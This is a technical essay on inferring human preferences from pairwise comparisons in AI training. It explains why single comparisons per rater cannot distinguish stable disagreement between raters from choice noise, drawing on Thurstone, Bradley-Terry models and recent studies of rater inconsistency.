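# Separating rater heterogeneity from choice noise when each rater gives one comparison

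## How preferences are inferred from pooled comparisons

Preference learning means working out what people want from the choices they make. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems depend on it. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, gather thousands of these judgments from many people, and train the system to give the kind of answers people picked. The people who judge, called raters here and annotators, labelers or voters elsewhere, often disagree. The reason matters because raters who want different things call for a different system than raters who want the same thing but choose unreliably.

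Suppose a developer asks 100 raters, once each, whether answer A or answer B is better, and 50 pick each. At least three populations would produce that split. In one, nobody has a preference, so everyone has to guess. In another, half the raters prefer A, half prefer B, and all of them would answer the same way every time. In a third, everyone has a mild preference that changes from day to day, so only about half of the people who picked A on Monday would pick it again on Friday. Either answer would suit the first population, but any single answer would fail half of the second, and to serve the third, the developer would have to know what each rater wants that day.

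The third population is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but mild preferences do look unstable.

Rater heterogeneity is the stable differences between raters' preferences. Choice noise is the variation in the answers one rater with fixed preferences would give if asked the same question repeatedly. The first population has only choice noise, the second has only rater heterogeneity, and the third does not fit either definition neatly.

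### Where the comparisons come from

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores every answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In one comparison from a public dataset, the question is who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The rater prefers the other model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the same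 comparisons.

The number of comparisons each rater gives varies widely. Paid raters give many. For example, MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four judgments on each of 10,461 comparisons from a pool of 227 people, an average of roughly 184 judgments per person. Visitors to a public website give far fewer. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

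Even when raters answer repeatedly, datasets often don't record which answers came from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, note that preference datasets typically keep no rater identifiers, which leaves as little as one bit of information per person. One reason is privacy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose collectors wanted data that nobody could trace to an individual, though they could still count a median of 67 comparisons per rater across 3,603 raters. A random code for each rater is enough to link answers without naming anyone. Another reason is probably that the usual fitting method doesn't use raters' identities, so collectors see little need to keep them.

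Public releases lose the link in different ways. The first version of HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, gave only the mean scores of five raters, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out; a later update added the individual judgments. In other open datasets, each rater judges a different set of answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to work around this, because disagreement about a pair can be observed only when more than one person judges it.

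Arena has published the data linking votes to voters separately from the text of the prompts and answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, study a log of 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. Arena derived the identifiers from network addresses, so each corresponds only roughly to one person, and the log contains no prompts or answers. Other Arena releases contain the text but link only some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting. Outsiders know even less about the preference data behind the leading commercial models. For example, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) could not establish how much preference data Google's developers had collected for Gemini.

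### The logistic choice rule and the pooled fit

A utility is a number that expresses how much a rater values an option. Utilities are hidden, so any method that infers them from choices needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the logistic choice rule, also called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If A's utility exceeds B's by 1, the rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that a rater chooses A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. These probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change them.

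*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) derives the logistic rule using a standard economic model. Each time a rater looks at an option, a random shock is added to its utility, and the rater picks the option with the larger total. The logistic rule follows if the shocks are independent and have a type-I extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Utility differences are measured relative to the size of the shocks, so a rater with preferences twice as strong and shocks twice as large would choose each option with the same probability.

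To fit utilities to data, one looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood of a set of comparisons is the product of the probabilities that the rule gives to each observed choice. In practice one maximizes its logarithm, which is a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_winner − u_loser))) ]

The pooled fit sums the log-likelihood over all comparisons from all raters, as if a single rater had made them. For the 100 raters who split evenly, a utility difference of 0 gives a log-likelihood of 100 × log 0.5 = −69.3, while a difference of 1 gives −81.3. The best value is 0 for all three populations. If 73 of the 100 had picked A, the best difference would have been log(73/27), about 0.99, whatever the reason for the split.

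Developers sometimes discard even the size of the split. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that common practice reduces several votes on a pair to one winner, so a 3-to-2 vote trains the model exactly as a 5-to-0 vote does. A pooled fit to the 3-to-2 pair alone would give a modest utility difference of 0.41 if it used all five votes, but would push the difference up without limit if it used only the winner.

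In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make no assumption about how raters choose. They show that, for each prompt and pair of answers, comparisons encode the probability that the first answer beats the second. When the comparisons are pooled from different raters, this is the choice probability, or the share of people who pick the first answer, whatever process generated the choices.

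A single utility function can match all the choice probabilities only if the odds multiply along chains. If A beats B 73% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1) and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time (7.4 to 1). Real populations need not follow this rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, the fit converges to the utility function whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

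They also ran the fit on synthetic data. When the probabilities obeyed the rule, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072. When no utility function could match the probabilities, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and more comparisons would not remove all of what remained. Pooled fitting is thus a reasonable way to estimate how a population splits on each question, with some distortion when the rule fails, but it cannot show why the population splits.

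### Weights, types and populations of types

Developers cannot estimate a separate utility for every possible answer, so they describe answers by their features. Under linear utility, a rater's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and a comparison depends only on the feature difference, the vector of differences between the two answers. For example, if a rater has weight 1.5 on accuracy and −0.5 on length, and answer A is 0.4 units more accurate and 0.8 units shorter than answer B, the utility difference is 1.5 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 1.0, and the rater picks A 73% of the time. In a working reward model, the features are the internal numbers of a language model and are rarely this easy to interpret. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 of them for the older LLaMA 7B. Fitting weights to these features amounts to an ordinary logistic regression.

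A rater's type is the rater's vector of weights. "Type" can also mean a group of raters who share one vector. A second rater who values accuracy just as much but likes long answers, with a length weight of +0.5, has a different type. For this rater, the same two answers differ in utility by only 0.2, so the probability of picking A drops to 55%.

A mixture model assumes a small number of hidden types, each with its own utility function and share of the population. The choice probability is the average over types, weighted by their shares. If 60% of raters are of the first type above and 40% of the second, 66% of the population picks A. The data don't show which type each rater belongs to, so the shares and each type's utility weights must all be estimated from the choices.

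A hierarchical model replaces the short list of types with a continuous population distribution, often a bell curve for each weight, and estimates the mean and spread of each curve. Fradkin and colleagues fitted such a model to 115,396 Arena votes. They estimate that the average user would pick an answer with a table over an otherwise identical answer without one 54% of the time. But the estimated spread is wide enough to imply that 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. A pooled fit would have shown only a slight overall preference for tables.

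### Too little data, or the wrong kind

The figure of 42% could be wrong for two different reasons. The first is too little data. When 100 raters split evenly, the true choice probability could plausibly be between 40% and 60%; with 10,000 raters, the range narrows to 49% to 51%. This is an ordinary statistical problem that more raters would solve. Fradkin and colleagues encountered a version of it when they tested their method on simulated votes. The method estimated large spreads in taste closely, but its estimates of small spreads could be near zero.

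Adding raters does not help estimate a quantity that the data do not identify. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. In Ge and colleagues' version of the definition, a property of the population is identifiable if any two populations that produce the same response probabilities also have the same value of that property. Two populations that produce the same response probabilities but differ in the property are therefore enough to show that it is not identified. The guessers and the firm halves are such a pair, because they produce the same response probabilities but differ in how much the raters disagree.

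Asking many different questions may not help. In a counterexample from Ge and colleagues, raters answer without noise, and half the population has some vector of weights while the other half has its exact negative. Every question then splits 50 to 50 whatever the weights are, so one answer per rater reveals nothing about them, however many questions are asked. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) extends this to statistical tests. If two populations have the same choice probabilities, any test on anonymous two-option answers will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, which is no better in the worst case than a coin toss.

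Identification depends on the stated assumptions, so stronger assumptions can identify more. The hierarchical model's estimate of the spread in tastes from unlinked votes relies on the assumptions that noise is logistic, that tastes follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that tastes are independent of the prompts and answers a user sees. Even with these assumptions, Fradkin and colleagues write that they cannot distinguish lasting differences between users from changes in one user's taste between votes. Some of the 42% may not have wanted a table that day. More unlinked votes would not separate these explanations, but repeated choices by the same users over a longer period would.

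### Thurstone's two readings

The ambiguity is as old as the method. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out how to turn comparisons into a scale. When a person looks at a handwriting specimen, its apparent excellence varies from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone defined the scale so that this variation follows a normal curve. The specimen with the higher apparent value at that moment wins the comparison. The law in full is

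S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their apparent values, and r is the correlation between fluctuations in those apparent values. x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favor of the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the simplest version, the spreads are equal and r is zero, so a 73% majority puts the specimens 0.87 spreads apart. The logistic rule has the same structure but uses a slightly different curve.

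Thurstone listed five cases, and the first two differ only in who does the judging. Case I concerns "the repeated judgments of a single observer", who compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each member judges each pair once. The spread in Case I is choice noise by construction, but in Case II it can come from noise, differences between people, or both, and the equation has only one term for it. Thurstone recognized that Case II required assuming that the values a whole group perceives in a specimen also follow a normal curve. He thought this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen. That condition excludes a population made up of two halves with firm, opposed preferences.

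In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone measured how serious people think various crimes are. He had 266 students each compare 19 offenses in all 171 possible pairs, and told them to underline one offense in every pair even if they had to guess. He had built his theory for one subject who goes through the list many times, but he applied it to 266 subjects who each went through it once, and called this "a weak point in the argument". He defended it by pointing to how well the scale fit the students' choices. The scale predicted, for example, that 83% of students would rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82% did, although some other predictions missed by 8 or 9 points.

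That is decent evidence that a normal curve describes the group. It doesn't show where the spread comes from, because 266 students with fixed opinions that followed the same curve would have produced the same proportions. By 1931, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone was treating a pair shown repeatedly to one subject and a pair shown once to a group as interchangeable, without comment. The crime study had collected more information, since each student answered all 171 questions on one form, but Thurstone's analysis used only the totals for each pair.

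## Which variation counts as preference and which as noise

Thurstone's group data mixed two sources of variation that standard statistics can separate, at least in theory. We score a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of answer B as −1. A rater's m is the average score they would get if they answered the same question many times, forgetting each earlier reply. A rater who always picks A has m = 1, one who picks A 90% of the time has m = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and one who guesses has m = 0. The population average of m, μ, carries the same information as the probability of choosing A, which is (1 + μ)/2.

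The variance of all answers then splits into two parts:

variance of answers = variance of m between raters + average variance within raters

1 − μ² = τ + average of (1 − m²)

The variation between raters, τ, is persistent disagreement, and the variation within raters is choice noise. Saravanan and colleagues, who define τ this way, stress that it is not the variance of the answers in a dataset, which is 1 − μ² regardless of how much of the split comes from disagreement and how much from noise.

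Suppose 60% of raters pick A 90% of the time (m = 0.8), and the other 40% pick A only 20% of the time (m = −0.6). Then μ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so 62% of the answers favor A, and the total variance is 1 − 0.24² = 0.942. The variance between raters is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.24)² + 0.4 × (−0.6 − 0.24)² = 0.470. The average variance within raters is 0.6 × (1 − 0.64) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.472. About half the variation is therefore persistent and half is noise. As with the even split earlier, we cannot recover these shares from one answer per rater, because the same 62% would result if all raters were alike (τ = 0) or if no rater's answer ever varied (τ = 0.942).

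Because τ describes answers, it is an imperfect measure of what people want. If two equal groups have opposite preferences, with utility differences of +1 and −1, people in both groups pick their preferred answer 73% of the time under the logistic choice rule, and τ is 0.21. With the same tastes but half as much noise, they would pick it 88% of the time, and τ would be 0.58. Differences in care can also raise τ. If everyone prefers A, but careful raters pick it 95% of the time and hasty ones 60%, an even mix of the two has a τ of 0.12.

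### Hard cases

Anyone who uses this definition has to decide what stays fixed when they imagine repeating the question. Most of the difficult cases depend on that decision.

When raters' tastes change with their mood, as in the earlier population where everyone had a mild preference that changed from day to day, τ depends on how far apart the repeated comparisons are. Two answers from the same rater in one sitting will usually match, so τ will be close to 1. If the repetitions are spread over months, every rater's m will be near 0, and so will τ. A reward model that will be used for months should probably treat these moods as noise, but an assistant that could detect what a user wants today should treat them as preference.

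Mood can still bias results when it is treated as noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that moods average out only if they are independent across raters and over time, and centered on a stable preference. If a whole team of paid raters works under strain for weeks, their answers may all shift in the same direction, and collecting more answers won't average the shift out. The shift would change μ and might not change τ. This hypothesis has not yet been tested, though there is a plan for testing it.

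When raters interpret a question differently, the resulting variation counts as preference. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Raters with different events in mind will pick different dates, and each will pick the same one every time, so τ is high even if they all just want the correct date. Unclear instructions can have the same effect: Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question would not expose this, because each rater applies one reading consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues would fix the instructions before trying to personalize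 the model.

In line with this advice, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts variation as noise if it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, which developers can generally fix. That seems right for instructions but less clearly right for ambiguous prompts, because users will keep typing the same words with different meanings. A deployed model has to handle this, perhaps by asking which meaning they intend.

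A rater who always picks the longer answer has m = 1 or m = −1 on every question where the lengths differ. The rater may like detail, which is a preference, or may be using length to finish the job without reading, which few developers would want to learn from. The rater's choices are the same in both cases, so τ cannot separate them. A developer would need another test, such as padding a bad answer with filler to see whether the rater still picks it.

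A habit of picking whichever answer comes second is easier to handle. A rater with this habit looks perfectly consistent if the order never changes, but when the developer shuffles the order, the habit gives m = 0 and becomes noise. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment on judgments of text and audio, reports that varying the order can reduce bias in the group average but increases disagreement between individuals.

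An indifferent rater who has to choose will probably guess, so m = 0 and the answer rightly counts as noise, because a guess shouldn't teach the model to favor either answer. But the forced choice doesn't record whether the rater was content with both answers or with neither, which would be useful to know. Chua and colleagues let people express this by having twenty Malaysian participants judge each of three chatbot answers per prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged each prompt, and on average they accepted 1.9 of the three answers. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won a majority. Chua and colleagues call these extra majority-backed answers a hidden consensus. But if participants had accepted answers at random at the same overall rate, about 80% of prompts would have met that standard, almost exactly the share observed. The study is therefore better evidence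 that individuals find several answers acceptable than that groups agree on which ones. It also doesn't establish indifference, since a participant who accepts two answers may still think one is better.

Finally, some raters have no view until somebody asks, and then form one from whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Under the definition, the rater's average leaning goes into m and the swings go into noise. That seems about right, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on.

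They object to swings in ratings that follow features a model should not learn, such as wording. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. If a developer uses only one wording, the effect of that wording becomes part of m and looks like a preference.

An answer that a rater gives consistently should not always count as a preference. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater without medical knowledge who every time rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Noise is not always a mistake either, since a rater who finds two answers equally good may pick each half the time.

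### Why raters disagree

The most detailed evidence from AI preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the individual judgments behind the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. It counts a pair as diverging when raters picked different winners, but leaves out pairs on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this measure, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

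The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers labeled the causes of 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

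| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
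| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from rater error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* goes further and attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in these datasets to pure annotation error. But the errors in the table are the chatbot's, such as invented facts, which some raters miss and others forgive. No category covers a rater who was tired or guessing, and the researchers could not have detected one because they inferred causes from the texts and did not ask anyone to answer again. Someone looking for a reason why raters disagreed can nearly always find one, since two answers nearly always differ in length or format.

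The study establishes that the answers had real differences for raters to disagree about. The sharp disagreements are better evidence of persistent disagreement than the rest, because strong preferences were more likely to stay the same in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues did look at repeated ratings, and were much more pessimistic. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rate chatbot answers, for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, and the researchers sorted these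 by apparent cause. They attributed 25 (57%) to non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion. They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and 4 as failures to do the task properly. Only one looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

The 57% is a share of the unstable cases, not of all ratings. In about 80% of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at most 15 points. The sorting also relies on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave anyone a reason to care. That judgment is easy to accept for a greeting, but harder to accept for most of what chatbots write.

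Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's scores for how harmful prompts are. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures did little to explain which raters were inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen for inconsistency in advance. If the gap in scores holds up, it is a serious problem for anyone who expects noise to cancel out. But part of it may come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

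### Keeping the differences between groups

A developer who knows something about raters' backgrounds could keep the differences between groups and discard the rest. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that does this. It assumes that each group, such as women or men, has one true label for every item. A rater gives the group's label with a probability that represents the rater's competence, and otherwise answers according to personal habit. The paper follows convention in calling any departure from the group's label "spam", even when it is honest disagreement.

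NUTMEG counts only the between-group part of τ as preference and counts the within-group part as noise. In the earlier example, suppose that 60% of men and 60% of women usually pick A, and the rest usually pick B. NUTMEG would treat most of the answers from those who usually pick B as spam, however firmly they held their view.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model. MACE assumes one true label for everyone, so a reliable member of the minority can look incompetent. The simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so the test conditions favored it.

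On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting how each demographic group's judgments of politeness were distributed, but the choice of method made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that the groups did not differ systematically in their offensiveness ratings. For example, some people take offense at encouragement that contains a swear word and others don't, regardless of age or gender.

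NUTMEG needs several answers per rater to estimate competence, about 17 in the simulation, so it doesn't suit single-comparison data. Group labels would still be useful for such data. If 75% of women and 49% of men pick A, and the two groups are the same size, this gap alone accounts for a variance of 0.07 between raters, so τ cannot be lower than that.

### Mostly error or mostly preference

Researchers who see disagreement as mostly error tend to judge a label by whether a model can predict it, while those who see disagreement as mostly preference tend to ask whether someone can give a good reason for the label. A careless choice between a long answer and a short one may look like an error by one test and a preference by the other.

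Some of the highest estimates of error come from automatic detection. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels a trained classifier rates as unlikely, to HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the human labels as potentially noisy. This is weak evidence of error, because a program that predicts the majority answer could flag every answer that goes against the majority, whether it came from a slip or a firm preference. In the example with a 62% majority, that would be 38% of answers.

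*RLTHF* (2025) has stronger evidence, because it tested the effect of changing the suspicious labels. It trained a reward model on the human labels, then reversed every label that the model contradicted. This affected 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals, so many of the original labels were evidently unhelpful for training. But the improvement may not come only from correcting mistakes. Reversing the labels also removes minority tastes, and a model that follows majority taste more closely could do better on average.

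*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for outright mistakes in HH-RLHF by selecting the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 test pairs and asking three AI models to judge them. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The 191 errors are about 2% of the test set, though the unchecked pairs probably contain more.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, because "disagreement" suggests that the different views cannot all be right. Some of the evidence comes from natural language inference, where raters decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels, but in 83% of responses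 they chose only one. This suggests that most raters had made up their minds and that much of the variation lay between people. That supports treating the variation as preference, although the same rater could be sure of a different answer next week.

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labeled 500 items and explained each label, then later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. A label counts as an error only if the reasons for it are invalid, not merely because it is unusual, so this test can clear a minority answer that an automatic detector would flag.

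Chew and colleagues reanalyzed these data using two definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more across items than across raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When it meant a label that the rater later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 across items and 1.19 across raters. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset mostly reflects stable differences between people. Four raters are limited evidence for that, especially as the 1.19 reflects differences in how often they rejected their own labels, which may depend on how self-critical they are. Chew and colleagues also found that certain pairs of raters accepted each other's explanations unusually often. This could reflect a shared interpretation, but they acknowledge that a shared shortcut or the same training would produce the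 same pattern.

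## What single comparisons reveal when the form of the noise is unknown

The 62% majority in the earlier example was compatible with a persistent disagreement τ of 0 and with one of 0.942. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which values of τ any split allows when each rater gives one answer. Their proof assumes only that each rater has some fixed probability of giving each answer, so it holds without utilities or the logistic rule.

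Saravanan and colleagues add to the earlier definitions the possibility that a rater has no answer, because the options seem tied or impossible to compare, or because the rater would rather not say. A form with two buttons can't record this. Let a be the probability that a given rater has no answer, and α the average of a across the population. They assume that a rater with no answer presses either button with equal probability, which adds nothing to the rater's average score m. Someone who has no answer 40% of the time must therefore have an m between −0.6 and 0.6, and in general |m| ≤ 1 − a.

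### The range of explanations for one split

Unlimited single answers determine μ, the population average of m, because the share picking A is (1 + μ)/2. They leave τ and α free within two limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Both limits follow from |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaged over raters, |m| is at most 1 − α. This average is also at least |μ|, since opposite leanings cancel in μ but not in |m|, so |μ| ≤ 1 − α, which is the first limit. For the second, m lies between −1 and 1, so m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, and the average of m² is at most 1 − α. Since τ is the average of m² minus μ², it is at most 1 − α − μ².

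We still have to show that every combination inside the limits can occur. For any allowed α, we can build two populations. In the first, all raters are alike, with m = μ and a = α, so τ = 0. In the second, each rater always responds the same way. A share (1 − α + μ)/2 always picks A, a share (1 − α − μ)/2 always picks B, and the remaining share α never has an answer. Since m² is 1 for raters who have an answer and 0 for the rest, its average is 1 − α and τ is at its maximum.

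The two populations have the same μ and α, so any mixture of them does too. But τ rises linearly from 0 to the ceiling as the share of unwavering raters grows, so it can take any value in between.

A 70/30 split means μ = 0.4. Each population in this table produces it:

| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Half are like that; of the rest, 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0.42 | 0 |
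| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 55% always pick A, 15% always pick B, 30% never have an answer | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| 40% always pick A, 60% never have an answer | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Everyone has no answer 60% of the time and picks A otherwise | 0 | 0.6 |

If there are no hidden non-answers, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84. In the last two populations, nobody prefers B, although B gets 30% of the votes.

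The ceiling on τ falls as the split becomes more lopsided, from 0.36 for a 90/10 split to 0.04 for 99/1. Near-unanimous votes therefore limit how much raters can disagree, but a developer who wants to know why raters disagree will mostly look at questions where the vote was close.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without an answer choose evenly because any other rule, or an unknown one, can only make the data less informative. If these raters instead pressed the first button 70% of the time, a population in which nobody had an answer would produce a 70/30 split, and even μ would no longer measure a preference.

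A cleverer statistical test would not help, because any two populations in the table generate every dataset with the same probability. A test that labels each dataset either "camps" or "identical" will therefore answer "camps" with the same probability, p, for the identical raters in the first row and the two firm camps in the third. It is wrong with probability p when the raters are identical and 1 − p when they form camps. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, whatever the sample size. A developer who initially thought camps were twice as likely as identical raters should still think so after a million votes.

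The same argument applies to decisions. If averaging the answers is right for one population and personalizing the model is right for the other, the probabilities of choosing wrongly for the two populations add up to at least 1. Saravanan and colleagues illustrated this by simulating three kinds of question with the same values of μ. The right response was to average out the noise for one kind, to personalize for another, and to ask further for the third. With 512 single answers per question, a rule that used only those answers performed near chance.

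### Adding more questions

Asking more questions gives more values of μ, but it may not narrow the range of τ and α for any one question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if nothing connects a rater's answers to different questions, each question can have its own τ and α anywhere within its own limits. They prove this by giving each rater an independent disposition for each question.

In practice, a rater who likes short answers to one prompt will probably like them for the next. Whether such connections between answers help depends on what one assumes about them, and Thurstone's assumption of a normal distribution helps very little.

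Suppose raters' preferences for A over B center on some average utility difference d. Each rater departs from d by a fixed taste shift, drawn from a normal curve with variance s². Each answer then adds fresh noise, drawn from another normal curve with variance n². The sum of two independent normal quantities is itself normal, with a variance equal to the sum of theirs, so the share picking A is

P(A over B) = Φ( d / √(s² + n²) )

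where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two variances enter only through their sum. Let d be 0.524 and let the variances add up to 1, which gives 70%. If all the variance is noise, τ is 0. If it is half taste and half noise, τ is about 0.27. If it is all taste, τ is 0.84. The share picking A is 70% in every case.

Adding more options doesn't separate taste from noise if each option has its own taste variance and its own noise variance. Thurstone counted the unknowns in this kind of problem and found that five handwriting specimens were enough, since they give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Those unknowns include a separate spread for each specimen except one, whose spread serves as the unit. But each spread combines taste and noise, so the group data could show that opinions of one specimen vary more than opinions of another, but not whether people disagree about the first or find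 it hard to judge.

With an assumption about the size of the noise, single comparisons can distinguish noise from differences in taste. Suppose A and B differ only in length, raters differ in how much they like length, and 70% pick A, the longer one. If that split came entirely from noise, and the noise stays the same size, doubling the difference in length raises A's share to 85%. If it came entirely from taste, the share stays at 70%, because each rater still prefers the same answer. Methods that assume logistic noise of a fixed size rely on contrasts like this.

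But if the noise grows in proportion to the difference, the noisy population also stays at 70%, and the contrast disappears. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of choice research, concludes that the variance of the random part is unlikely to be constant between people or within one person, and that the random part often depends on the options' attributes. A fixed noise size is therefore a substantial assumption.

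### Reading the logistic rule without any noise

Under the logistic rule, the share of the population picking A over B is the same whether raters draw new random shocks every time they look at an option or draw them once and keep them for life. Shocks that are redrawn each time act as choice noise. If raters keep their shocks, each has a fixed utility for every option and always ranks the options the same way. In 1960 the mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak showed more generally that choosing by randomly drawn utilities is equivalent to choosing by a randomly drawn ranking.

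For example, take three answers with logistic odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C, and so 4 to 1 for A over C. On the noisy reading, all raters share the utilities 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and choose unreliably. On the other reading, there are six kinds of rater, one for each possible ranking, and they always answer according to their ranking. Out of every 105 raters, the numbers of each kind are:

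| Ranking, best first | Number out of 105 |
|---|---|
| ABC | 40 |
| BAC | 24 |
| ACB | 20 |
| CAB | 10 |
| BCA | 6 |
| CBA | 5 |

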